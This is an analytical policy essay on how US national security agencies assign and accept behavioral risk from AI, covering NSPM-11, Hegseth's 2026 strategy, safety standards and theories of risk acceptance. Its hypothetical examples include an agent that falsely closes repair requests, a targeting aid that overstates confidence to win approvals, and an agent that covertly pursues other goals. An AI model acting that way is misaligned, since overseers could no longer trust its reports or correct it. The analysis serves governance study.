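National security agencies had a similar arrangement for about twenty months. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, together with a framework for governing AI in national security. The framework banned some uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the result. For other uses, which the framework called high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks and test the AI in realistic conditions, but their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

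NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The White House replaced them with a four-part policy, two parts of which concern who accepts behavioral risk.

The assurance clause requires the "national security enterprise" (the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role) to assure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to correct the system when necessary. The agent that closes repair requests without arranging repairs is poorly steered, but the office still has some control if it inspects a sample of closed requests every week and can reopen them.

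These definitions describe misalignment more directly than anything in FISMA or DoD's tables of threats. But the duty falls on the whole enterprise, and no particular official has to certify that a model is steerable enough. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should at least guarantee that someone in government hears about a new version before it goes live, but the White House does not specify who approves it.

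Under the accountability clause, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. The obligations, listed just before the clause, require agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy and not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The clause therefore covers a good deal of misuse, but only a generous reading would extend it to unintentional model errors, such as a false spending figure or a truck labeled as a rocket launcher.

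NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later policies. The main ones that bear on risk acceptance are these:

| Due in 2026 | Policy | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Revision of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of War |
| September 3 | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| September 3 | Classified annex on sensitive matters | Not specified |
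| October 3 | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and director of the National Security Agency |
| October 3 | Standard methods for TEVV | Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency, and Director of National Intelligence |

The governance policy matters most. The White House wants it to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, and mentions M-25-21 as an example. A close copy of M-25-21 would require a named person to sign for the risk of each high-impact use, while a looser version might require only reports. Until such a policy takes effect, neither the 2024 framework nor M-25-21 covers national security agencies, so they must rely on their own rules.

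The joint strategy may help less with behavioral risk than its title suggests, because its stated purpose is to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability. The TEVV methods could help more, because two officials can hardly divide a risk sensibly if they use different tests of how often the model fails.

The revised directive was still pending on July 24, about six weeks before it was due, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Even after the deadlines pass, it is hard to tell whether some of the other documents are finished, because the annex is classified and White House officials review the joint strategy and the TEVV methods before publication.

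### System safety and the rank of the signer

Long before weapons engineers used large AI models, they had a way to match the official who signs for a risk to the seriousness of the danger. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that hurts people, damages property or harms the environment. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the current edition.

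Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cost someone at least a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The two ratings give a level of risk:

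| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the Department of Defense's instruction on engineering, a program manager can accept low and medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, can accept serious risks. Only the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official in a military service or defense agency, can accept a high risk. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the future users, equivalent in rank to the person accepting it, must formally agree.

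In the RMF, by contrast, one authorizing official can accept every risk in a system, however serious. The safety standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design, add a protective device or install a warning, in that order. Written procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. The main safeguard for many AI systems is an instruction to staff to check the output, which belongs in that last group.

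Under the standard, engineers assign each software function a control category based on its autonomy and whether other parts of the system could make up for its failure. A function with more control over a more dangerous outcome needs more rigorous analysis and testing. This suits AI fairly well, because an agent that can fire something needs different treatment from an assistant that can only suggest something, even if they run on the same model. But a speaker at a 2023 National Defense Industrial Association conference pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning.

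The 2023 amendment added civilian harm to the standard under a Pentagon plan to protect civilians in war (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The definition includes deaths and injuries among civilians and damage to civilian property during hostilities. The plan called for safety reviews to consider weapon features such as the ability to abort after launch or to reduce the size of the blast. Those features limit what a weapon does after somebody has chosen a target. The plan also aimed to reduce the chance of choosing the wrong target, but that was a separate objective and not the reason for the amendment.

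### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets need the most senior approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary may waive the review. These rules date from January 2023, the date of the latest revision as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The update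 ordered by NSPM-11 may change them.

The reviewers look at behavior as well as security. They want evidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. So the Pentagon already accepts that, for some systems, an authorizing official should not decide alone whether the system behaves well enough.

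The review has exceptions, including one for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds and ranks possible targets for the operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, argues that this line is out of date. It proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The senior reviewers would then have to assess many more AI tools, and would need more time or more staff.

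### One targeting aid, several signatures

In an invented example, an army unit wants an aid that studies drone video and marks vehicles that look like rocket launchers. The aid can't fire anything. An operator decides which marks to pass on, and a commander approves any strike.

The authorizing official accepts the risk that someone might alter the model or intercept the video. The official also sees from the test results how often the model mistakes trucks for launchers, but isn't responsible for those errors. M-25-21 doesn't apply, because the aid is part of a national security system. The senior review doesn't apply either, because a person selects every target.

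That leaves system safety. If the program office has listed the mislabeling of civilian trucks as a hazard, its severity is catastrophic, because people could die. The probability is harder to settle because it depends on how many mistakes the office assumes people will catch. If the office expects the aid to mark 100 civilian trucks as launchers during its service life, and operators and commanders catch 95 of these mistakes, five wrongful strikes would follow. The standard would class that as probable, which makes the risk high, and the component acquisition executive would have to accept it. If the office assumes instead that people will catch 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, the chance of even one wrongful strike is about one in ten. The standard could class that as remote, which would make the risk serious rather than high, and a program executive officer could accept it.

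The rank of the official who signs therefore depends on an assumption about how alert tired operators will be late at night. A program office that wants to avoid going to the top official has a reason to assume they will be alert. Testing operators on recorded video with known mistakes would give a better estimate, and a user representative would be right to insist on such a test before agreeing.

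The commander approves strikes one at a time and usually signs nothing about the aid itself. The law and the chain of command hold the commander responsible for those decisions, but that differs from accepting a stated error rate in advance. A commander who has never seen the rate can't allow for it. Put together, the existing routes leave several gaps:

| What could go wrong | Who signs for the risk beforehand |
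|---|---|
| An intruder alters the model | Authorizing official |
| The aid marks a civilian truck as a launcher | An acquisition official whose rank depends on the level of risk, if the program has listed the hazard; otherwise no one |
| The aid misses a real launcher, which then fires on troops | No one |
| Operators come to trust the aid and approve almost every mark | No one, unless the program has listed it as a cause of wrongful strikes |
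| After retraining on operators' approvals, the aid overstates its confidence to win more of them | No one, unless someone has foreseen it |
| A new version of the model makes different mistakes | Authorizing official for its security; no one for its behavior unless the program reassesses the hazard |
| An operator uses the aid to follow a person unlawfully | Authorizing official for access controls and monitoring |

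The missed launcher falls outside both the safety and the security definitions. The enemy kills the troops on purpose, so their deaths aren't a mishap under the safety standard. Nobody broke into the system, so there is no security failure either. Testers may well record how many launchers the aid misses, and a sensible program will set a limit. But none of these processes requires a named person to accept the remaining misses before the unit starts relying on the aid.

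The program could also bypass the safety process by accident. The standard is written for a system with a program manager and a list of hazards. If the unit instead builds the aid on a general-purpose model already available on its classified network, the aid may look like ordinary office software. The authorizing official could then be the only person to sign off on it.

### Whether two signers would rely on each other

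A critic of divided acceptance would predict that both officials will sign without examining the model closely. The authorizing official will skim the test results because a commander has already accepted the error rate, and the commander will assume from the valid ATO that somebody has checked whether the model works.

Adding a second reviewer could make things worse. If one careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the serious problems in a package, two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 4 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, together they would miss 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for one careful reviewer.

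This is a strong objection to having two officials approve the same risk, but a weaker one to having them approve different risks. If the authorizing official accepts the risk of intrusions and the commander accepts the risk of wrong target marks, neither can rely on the other's signature as a check on their own decision. The larger danger is then a risk assigned to neither official, such as the missed launcher.

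The safety standard offers a partial answer. Each program keeps a tracking system that records every known hazard, what the program did about it, and who accepted the remaining risk. The same kind of list could cover security and behavior together, with one name beside each risk, so a blank beside the missed launcher would be hard to overlook. NIST already requires joint authorizing officials to keep a similar record.

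The list also needs a rule for risks nobody has thought to include. The mission owner is the natural choice to take responsibility for them, because that person decides every day whether to keep using the model and will often be the first to hear that something is wrong. Although the mission owner can't give informed consent to an unknown failure, they can agree in advance to report it and stop using the model until someone has assessed it.

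An authorizing official could start on this without a new policy by requiring, as a condition of the ATO, that the aid stay off until the commander accepts in writing its measured rates of false marks and missed launchers.

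## The view that leaders should accept more behavioral risk to field AI sooner

Testing operators on recorded video and getting a commander's written acceptance would improve the decision about the targeting aid, but both take time, and the unit would go without the aid while it waited. People who want leaders to accept more behavioral risk begin their argument with that delay. The documents in an authorization package describe what might go wrong if a system is used, but none of them has to describe the risks of going without it, such as a tired analyst missing a launcher.

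Secretary Pete Hegseth made this view official policy in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In his words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. The sentence appears to concern only misalignment, but in practice the policy also covers model error, because Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles in testing generally, and a shortened test can miss an invented figure as easily as an agent that cheats.

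### The 30-day rule and faster reciprocity

Hegseth describes military AI as a race that the faster learner will win, and complains about working with models that are "months or years old". The strategy therefore directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also makes speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models.

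The rule requires the CDAO to make 30-day deployment possible, but it doesn't require an authorizing official to approve any particular model by day 30. The deadline comes only from this strategy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes a one-month mandate to NSPM-11, but the published memorandum contains none, and *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) lists only directives due in 90 or 120 days.

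The 30-day rule suits tests that staff prepare in advance and rerun on each new version, but it leaves little room for slower ones. The logistics office could repeat its test of 500 inspection reports, which would take one employee about two working weeks at ten minutes a summary. However many testers it hired, no office could find out in a month whether operators grow careless after half a year with a reliable aid.

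The strategy also calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity on behalf of pace-pushing leaders". The push for reciprocity predates the current administration. In the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the deputy secretary told officials to reuse one another's tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great", and directed that deadlocks go to the chief information officer. That exception suits servers better than models, because encryption that works for one office will usually work for the next, while a model's error rate depends on the task. An official who thought a model was secure but made too many errors for a new purpose would have trouble invoking the exception.

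So far the department has not reached the speed it wants. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but by Vincent's account it arrived on August 31. The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, and gave them six months to produce a first demonstration. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed that deadline and has not said where the projects stand. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported an authorization taking less than six months.

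### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth lists ATOs and "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate. To remove them, the strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to more senior leaders. The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the board and can therefore waive tests, also receives monthly figures on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy AI.

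Congress set some requirements in law, so the board cannot waive them. They include FISMA's duties and several AI requirements added by the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act's additions include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, a steering committee on the future of AI, and security requirements for AI that the department buys. Section 1512 of the act also required a review, due on August 31, of how the department secures its AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

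Hegseth can presumably delegate only powers that the secretary holds, which would also put rules from the White House out of the board's reach. On that reading, the requirements divide like this:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect systems in proportion to the possible harm; test controls every year; report major incidents | FISMA | No |
| Set up a framework for assessing AI models | Defense authorization act | No |
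| Follow the RMF on systems outside national security | OMB circular | Probably not |
| Obtain an ATO in the form the department prescribes | Department instruction | Yes, if the substitute still meets FISMA and OMB policy |
| Put a model's test results in the authorization package | Department guide | Yes, though the guide was never strictly binding |
| Submit an autonomous weapon to senior review | Department directive | Apparently, except where Congress has legislated |

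The tests of model behavior are mostly in the lower half of the table, where the board has the most freedom. FISMA protects the upper half, but it requires only that officials reduce risk "to an acceptable level" and lets the agency set that level. A secretary who wants officials to tolerate more errors can therefore change what the department considers acceptable without waiving anything.

It is unknown whether the board has waived any behavioral test. Public accounts of its work mention no specific waiver. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting the overdue removal of obstacles but name no requirement that it waived. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, whereas civilian agencies must publish a summary when they waive OMB's practices for high-impact AI.

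In an interview with Kirkland (2026) in *Professor*, Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts specialist at George Washington University, pointed out that the strategy also mentions no compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace the ones the board removes. For example, the board could let the logistics office skip the 500-report test for a new model but require its staff to check 300 summaries in the first month instead of the usual 100.

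The Department of Homeland Security has gone further in one respect by allowing its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its updated AI directive, including the bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, October 2026).

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Pentagon had begun to change the authorization process before Hegseth issued the strategy. In September 2025 it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC). The Pentagon criticized the old framework for relying on "static checklists and manual processes" and promised automated, continuous monitoring that would keep systems in a "constant ATO posture".

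The DoD CIO's new *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* has five phases, but they contain the same seven steps as before. The Design phase covers Prepare, Categorize and Select. Build corresponds to Implement, Test to Assess, Onboard to Authorize, and Operations to Monitor. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still listed the old instruction as policy in November, after the new construct was announced.

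An official therefore still signs, but others also decide whether a system can join the department's network and stay on it. Before it joins, a cybersecurity service provider (a unit that defends networks) reviews its risks and critical controls. The provider can connect the system fully, or connect it in part and isolate it pending further review. Once the system is running, the provider's watch officer can disconnect it if the risk becomes high, possibly long before the authorizing official has read a report about it.

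The construct also moves systems toward continuous authorization, which under a Department of Defense memorandum (2022) has no expiry date as long as the system maintains the required risk posture. The original authorization to operate (ATO) stays in force, and only the rules for renewing it change.

Replacing periodic review with constant monitoring makes sense for security, but it could be a loss for behavior. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* describes monitoring for "threats, vulnerabilities, and compliance gaps". A model could start inventing figures without producing any of these, and the watch officer would see a healthy system. An expiry date at least made somebody look at the model again. An agency that removes the date needs another trigger for review, based on the model's behavior, such as the logistics office's monthly check.

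The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Congress that her office was refining the ATO process and reviewing everyone's roles to "embed a bias for action". *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026) gives no details of the new process. At a conference, Davies also urged the department to "assume a level of compromise" (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*). In network security, that means expecting some intruders to get in and limiting the damage they can do.

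Limiting a model's authority offers a better case for accepting behavioral risk than the race to field AI does. An office can assume that its model will sometimes be wrong, deny it the power to approve payments or close requests, and then deploy it early. The official then accepts more errors but not much more harm.

### Whether a statement of risk appetite accepts any risk

Davies said in February, "The secretary has accepted acquisition risk today to decisively reduce operational risk tomorrow" (quoted in Lopez, 2026, *CIO Says 'Bold' Changes Coming to War Department IT Efforts*). If the secretary has already accepted the risk, an authorizing official may be unsure what is left to decide.

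The strategy leaves nearly every decision about accepting risk from model behavior still to be made. Hegseth has the authority to accept a risk, and the strategy counts as a record, but it names no system and states no residual risk. It doesn't specify how many wrong answers are tolerable, who would be harmed by them or when to switch a model off. Acquisition risk is also different from behavioral risk, since it is mainly the risk that a purchase turns out late, costly or useless.

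The strategy is better understood as a statement of risk appetite, meaning how much risk an organization is willing to take to achieve its aims. NIST puts that decision in the Prepare step, long before anyone signs an authorization. Leaders are entitled to make it, and there is a good argument that they should. An official who authorizes a model that fails may have to explain the failure to investigators, while one who delays a useful model for a year will probably hear little about it. If every official responds to those incentives, the department will be more cautious than its leaders would choose, and only someone above the officials can correct that.

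However, the strategy is too general to follow as an instruction. Suppose a new model for the logistics office works much faster than the old one but makes twice as many flawed summaries, so that about 8 a month get past staff instead of 4. Under the strategy, one official could approve the new model, and another could refuse it on the ground that paying invoices faster has nothing to do with beating an adversary.

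A more useful statement would set limits for a class of systems. For example, it might let officials accept up to ten uncaught flaws per 1,000 outputs in unclassified office tools whose mistakes staff can reverse. The new model would pass, and because the statement would specify the risk, the secretary would have come close to accepting it personally. Someone would still have to confirm that the assistant belonged to that class and that the figure of 8 was right. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* describes a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for categories of risk in advance so that low-risk uses can go ahead quickly.

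The general statement does not accept risk on officials' behalf, but it still affects them. It describes ATOs as something to eliminate when they get in the way, and it promises help to leaders who push to move faster. An official who refuses an authorization has to justify going against the secretary's stated preference, while one who approves can cite that preference but is still the only person who signs.

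### Fielding models without the means to evaluate them

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 George Washington University law article, disputes the premise that oversight and speed trade off. It argues that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". On its account, the burden of justification has moved from programs that want to skip a test to testers who want to keep one. The article adds that the department is gaining the power to waive requirements while losing, through retirements, buyouts and layoffs, the procurement staff who could judge which ones to waive.

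This criticism is strongest where the waived requirement produced evidence about model behavior, and weaker where it mainly produced paperwork. Many of the department's critics would welcome the removal of requirements of the second kind. Kane and Chaudhry, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, call the removal of barriers "long overdue", but they object that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem".

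By their account, two offices could evaluate generative models independently, but neither has the means. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The office that oversees responsible AI lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department therefore relies on benchmarks that vendors supply.

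Congress tried to help in the 2026 defense act by authorizing a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee on AI governance. Although the department can't waive a statutory duty, Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the deadlines for all three had passed and that none existed.

Kane and Chaudhry's remedy would give the strategy's supporters much of what they want. It would speed up security accreditation by granting it provisionally, by default, to models that change often and monitoring them continuously afterwards. It would also require a separate, independent test, never to be relaxed, of whether the model does what the vendor claims, under which conditions, and how it fails.

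The proposal fits the problem well because the security review and the behavioral test are slow for different reasons. The review takes a year or more partly because offices repeat one another's work. A behavioral test can be quick if it already exists, but the department doesn't have the specialists to build one. Hegseth's board can shorten the security review by waiving steps, but waiving steps in the behavioral test saves time only by giving the official less evidence about the model.

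### Whether delay costs more than it saves

Supporters of faster fielding can answer that critics count only the casualties a model might cause. If the model would protect troops, then each month of testing also leaves some troops dead or injured because they didn't have it.

An invented example shows when this argument succeeds. A base loses an average of one soldier a month to drones that its lookouts miss, and a new detection aid would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying the aid for three months of extra testing would lead to 1.5 more deaths on average. But the aid might have a fault that leads crews to shoot down a friendly aircraft with three people aboard. Judged by lives alone, the testing is worthwhile only if it has a greater than 50% chance of finding such a fault and preventing the accident. If testers could do the same work in one month, the delay would lead to an average of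 0.5 more deaths, and a chance greater than one in six would be enough.

The danger has a precedent. Kane and Chaudhry recount that in 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task, and its operators had learned to trust it.

So Hegseth's comparison of the two risks can favor either fielding early or waiting, depending on the system. It may well favor fielding a drone detector early in a war, but it does not support rushing the assistant that drafts reports to Congress, where a delay means extra staff hours. The example also shows that faster testing helps both sides of the argument, since it reduces the time needed to find the fault. An earlier proposal from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, was accordingly limited to urgent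 and emerging capabilities, which could take an "off-ramp" from the ordinary ATO decision.

Another argument for fielding AI sooner is that soldiers find faults in a week that laboratories miss. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years". Much commercial software improves this way, and no test on old reports will reveal every way real users confuse a model.

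An office learns about a model's errors from field use only if someone notices and records them. This is easy with the logistics assistant, because an employee can check its output against the report, but much harder with targeting. Kane and Chaudhry write that American forces used AI to help generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and made 13,000 strikes over 38 days. They say nobody can tell how many of the system's identifications were correct. The latest public figures come from a 2024 evaluation, in which the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The campaign evidently produced no newer public figures. Classified ones may exist, though Kane and Chaudhry doubt it.

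Lawfare has published a more general version of this objection, that military institutions "weaken—or in some cases invert" the feedback that corrects mistakes elsewhere. The strategy's measures could add to the problem. Hegseth ordered figures on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not error rates, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage would rise if operators came to trust a model too much.

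Hegseth also told the CDAO to write criteria for "robust experimentation" with AI. Those criteria could require each unit to check a random sample of a model's outputs from its first day of use and report the number of errors to the authorizing official.

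## The view that no one can accept a risk they do not understand

Checking a sample of outputs shows an official how often a model makes mistakes that people know how to spot, but it reveals little about failures that are rare, hidden or unlike anything the checkers have seen. According to the fourth view, an official who signs for behavior that nobody understands has recorded a decision to run the system but has not accepted a risk. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form without learning what the operation involves has not given informed consent.

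Formally, risk acceptance needs only a stated risk, a record, and a signer with authority. The fourth view adds four conditions:

- Knowledge: the signer knows roughly what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it could be.
- Standing: the signer is entitled to impose the risk on the people who would bear it.
- Freedom: the signer could refuse.
- Answerability: the signer will have to answer for the result.

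Federal law on information systems does not list these conditions. They draw on the work of an economist, a philosopher and a political theorist who wrote about business, technology and large organizations.

### Where the conditions come from

The knowledge condition rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A life insurer can't tell which of its healthy customers will die this year, but it can predict fairly well how many will. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Knight's examples include Lloyd's underwriters, who were close to guessing when they insured businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation.

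Few real decisions rest on probabilities as well known as those in life insurance. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that almost all decisions are made under uncertainty, and that people treat the probabilities as known because they could not otherwise cope. Accepting a risk can therefore require only rough knowledge of it, and how rough depends on what is at stake. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, although the evidence hasn't changed. Similarly, a test that justifies using a model to summarize invoices may not justify using it to choose targets.

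A person can understand a risk fully and still have no right to impose it on others. Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because anyone could then veto a neighbor's car or coal fire. Comparing total benefits with total risks would not work either, because it could allow one person to bear all the risk for other people's benefit.

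Hansson illustrates the second problem with a gas leak at a factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so counting expected deaths favors sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him. His proposal, which he calls preliminary, is that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

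Freedom and answerability come from work on the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people contributed. A model's developer, the assessor who tested it, the office that gave it a task and the official who signed may all contribute to the same failure. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He interprets both excuses narrowly. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and an official who had to choose between two bad options still made a choice. Pressure from superiors therefore doesn't excuse a signature if the official could realistically have refused.

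Requiring answerability is meant to keep acceptance from being an empty gesture. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) describes the familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure, suffers few consequences, and by doing so often ends the search for others who contributed. Knight gives another reason for the requirement. He writes, with some skepticism, that modern society is organized on the theory that people make better predictions when they bear the results themselves.

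### Model error

The logistics office's assistant comes close to meeting all four conditions. Nobody knows which of next month's summaries will be wrong, but the office can roughly estimate how many from its test, so this is a risk in Knight's sense. The office bears most of the harm. A contractor whose payment goes astray can complain, and benefits from faster payment in other months.

Some frequent errors harm people outside the organization that accepts the risk. Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model wrongly suspends one honest claim in 200. The official knows the rate, so the question is whether the official has the right to accept that risk on claimants' behalf. Quicker payments for everyone and a fast appeal might make this fair to a claimant who loses a month's rent money. But if nearly all the wrongful suspensions fall on people with irregular work, those people could be worse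 off even though claimants as a group gain. Hansson added the word "equitable" to his rule because of a similar case, a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains only slightly from it. The agency would learn from more testing who is losing out, but that knowledge wouldn't entitle it to continue.

Knight's account also shows when a measured error rate can mislead. Insuring buildings is harder than insuring lives partly because fires spread, so losses come in clusters. Errors can also cluster when offices share a model. If a new version misreads a common form, every office that uses the form will make the same mistake in the same week. An official who has accepted a small, steady error rate may then face thousands of errors at once.

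### Misuse

According to Thompson, executives can be held responsible for wrongdoing if they had reason to know that wrongdoing of that kind was likely, even if they couldn't foresee the specific case. An authorizing official can't foresee which analyst will look up a former spouse, but agencies have disciplined employees for this kind of prying for decades. An official who authorizes a model with access to personal records therefore can't claim to have been unaware of the risk.

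Past cases are a weaker guide to how often misuse will happen. They include only the people who were caught, and they date from a time when a thorough search took days. Misusers also respond to safeguards, whereas invented figures don't become harder to catch because someone is checking for them. Knight treats forecasting other people's conduct as a different skill from forecasting natural events, and someone who is good at testing models may not be good at forecasting what people will do.

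Hansson's discussion of traffic helps with the question of standing. Drivers may expose one another to danger because each gains the same freedom to drive. The former spouse gets no matching right to search the agency's records, so the agency must argue more broadly that the public, including the former spouse, benefits from its work and that the agency restricts and punishes abuse. That argument is plausible for a system with good access controls and audit logs, but much less plausible for a model that could help a user attack strangers, where past cases are few and the victims may have no connection with the agency.

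### Misalignment

Some misalignment is no harder to accept than ordinary error. The maintenance agent's false closures are an example, because the office can count and reverse them. The difficult case is an agent that nearly always behaves as intended but pursues some other goal in a few situations that nobody has identified.

The knowledge condition fails here partly because there is no group of similar cases to count. No insurer has records showing how many of 10,000 comparable agents in comparable jobs went wrong. Even a long record with an old model is only loosely relevant to a new one.

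Rare failures can also go unnoticed among common ones. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent. Ordinary variation would hide the five additional cases, although five cases of a very rare disease would be obvious. Similarly, if 100 of every 1,000 repair requests went wrong for ordinary reasons and the agent deliberately mishandled five more, the total would look normal. Only a close study of individual requests could reveal the five.

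Studies may fail to detect a risk that is still too large to accept. Hansson estimates that even sensitive health studies can miss an additional lifetime risk of death of about one in 100, while the usual proposed thresholds for a negligible risk are one in 100,000 or one in a million. AI tests have different limits, but a system with "no failures observed" may likewise carry a risk too large for an official to accept.

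The standing condition is hardest to meet when harm could spread beyond the system. Suppose the maintenance agent can also edit a software library that a dozen other agencies install automatically. A harmful change would reach systems whose officials never saw the agent's authorization package. NIST has an authorizing official accept risk to other organizations and the Nation, but that wording doesn't obviously give a depot's official the right to put another agency's hospital records at risk. In the most extreme case, people would lose the ability to correct or switch off a powerful system. Almost everyone would bear that risk, and nobody could reverse the harm.

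Hansson argues that choosing the option with the best expected result makes sense for road safety, because there are so many accidents that good and bad luck even out. Harm on the scale of a nuclear war can't be averaged out this way. Holding the official answerable also means little, because losing a job or a pension bears no relation to the damage. Thompson makes a similar point about oil spills and financial crises, where the harm exceeds what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even together.

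### The Challenger waivers

NASA's handling of a faulty seal on the space shuttle shows what can happen when officials repeatedly accept a risk they don't understand. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas, the second as a backup. By December 1982, tests had convinced managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center that the backup might not work once the joint flexed under pressure. A program rule required most flight systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver.

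L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Another manager involved in the waiver said he had assumed that both seals would work except in extreme cases. The waiver met the formal definition of risk acceptance because it had a stated risk, a record and a signer with authority, but it was based on an incorrect understanding of the joint.

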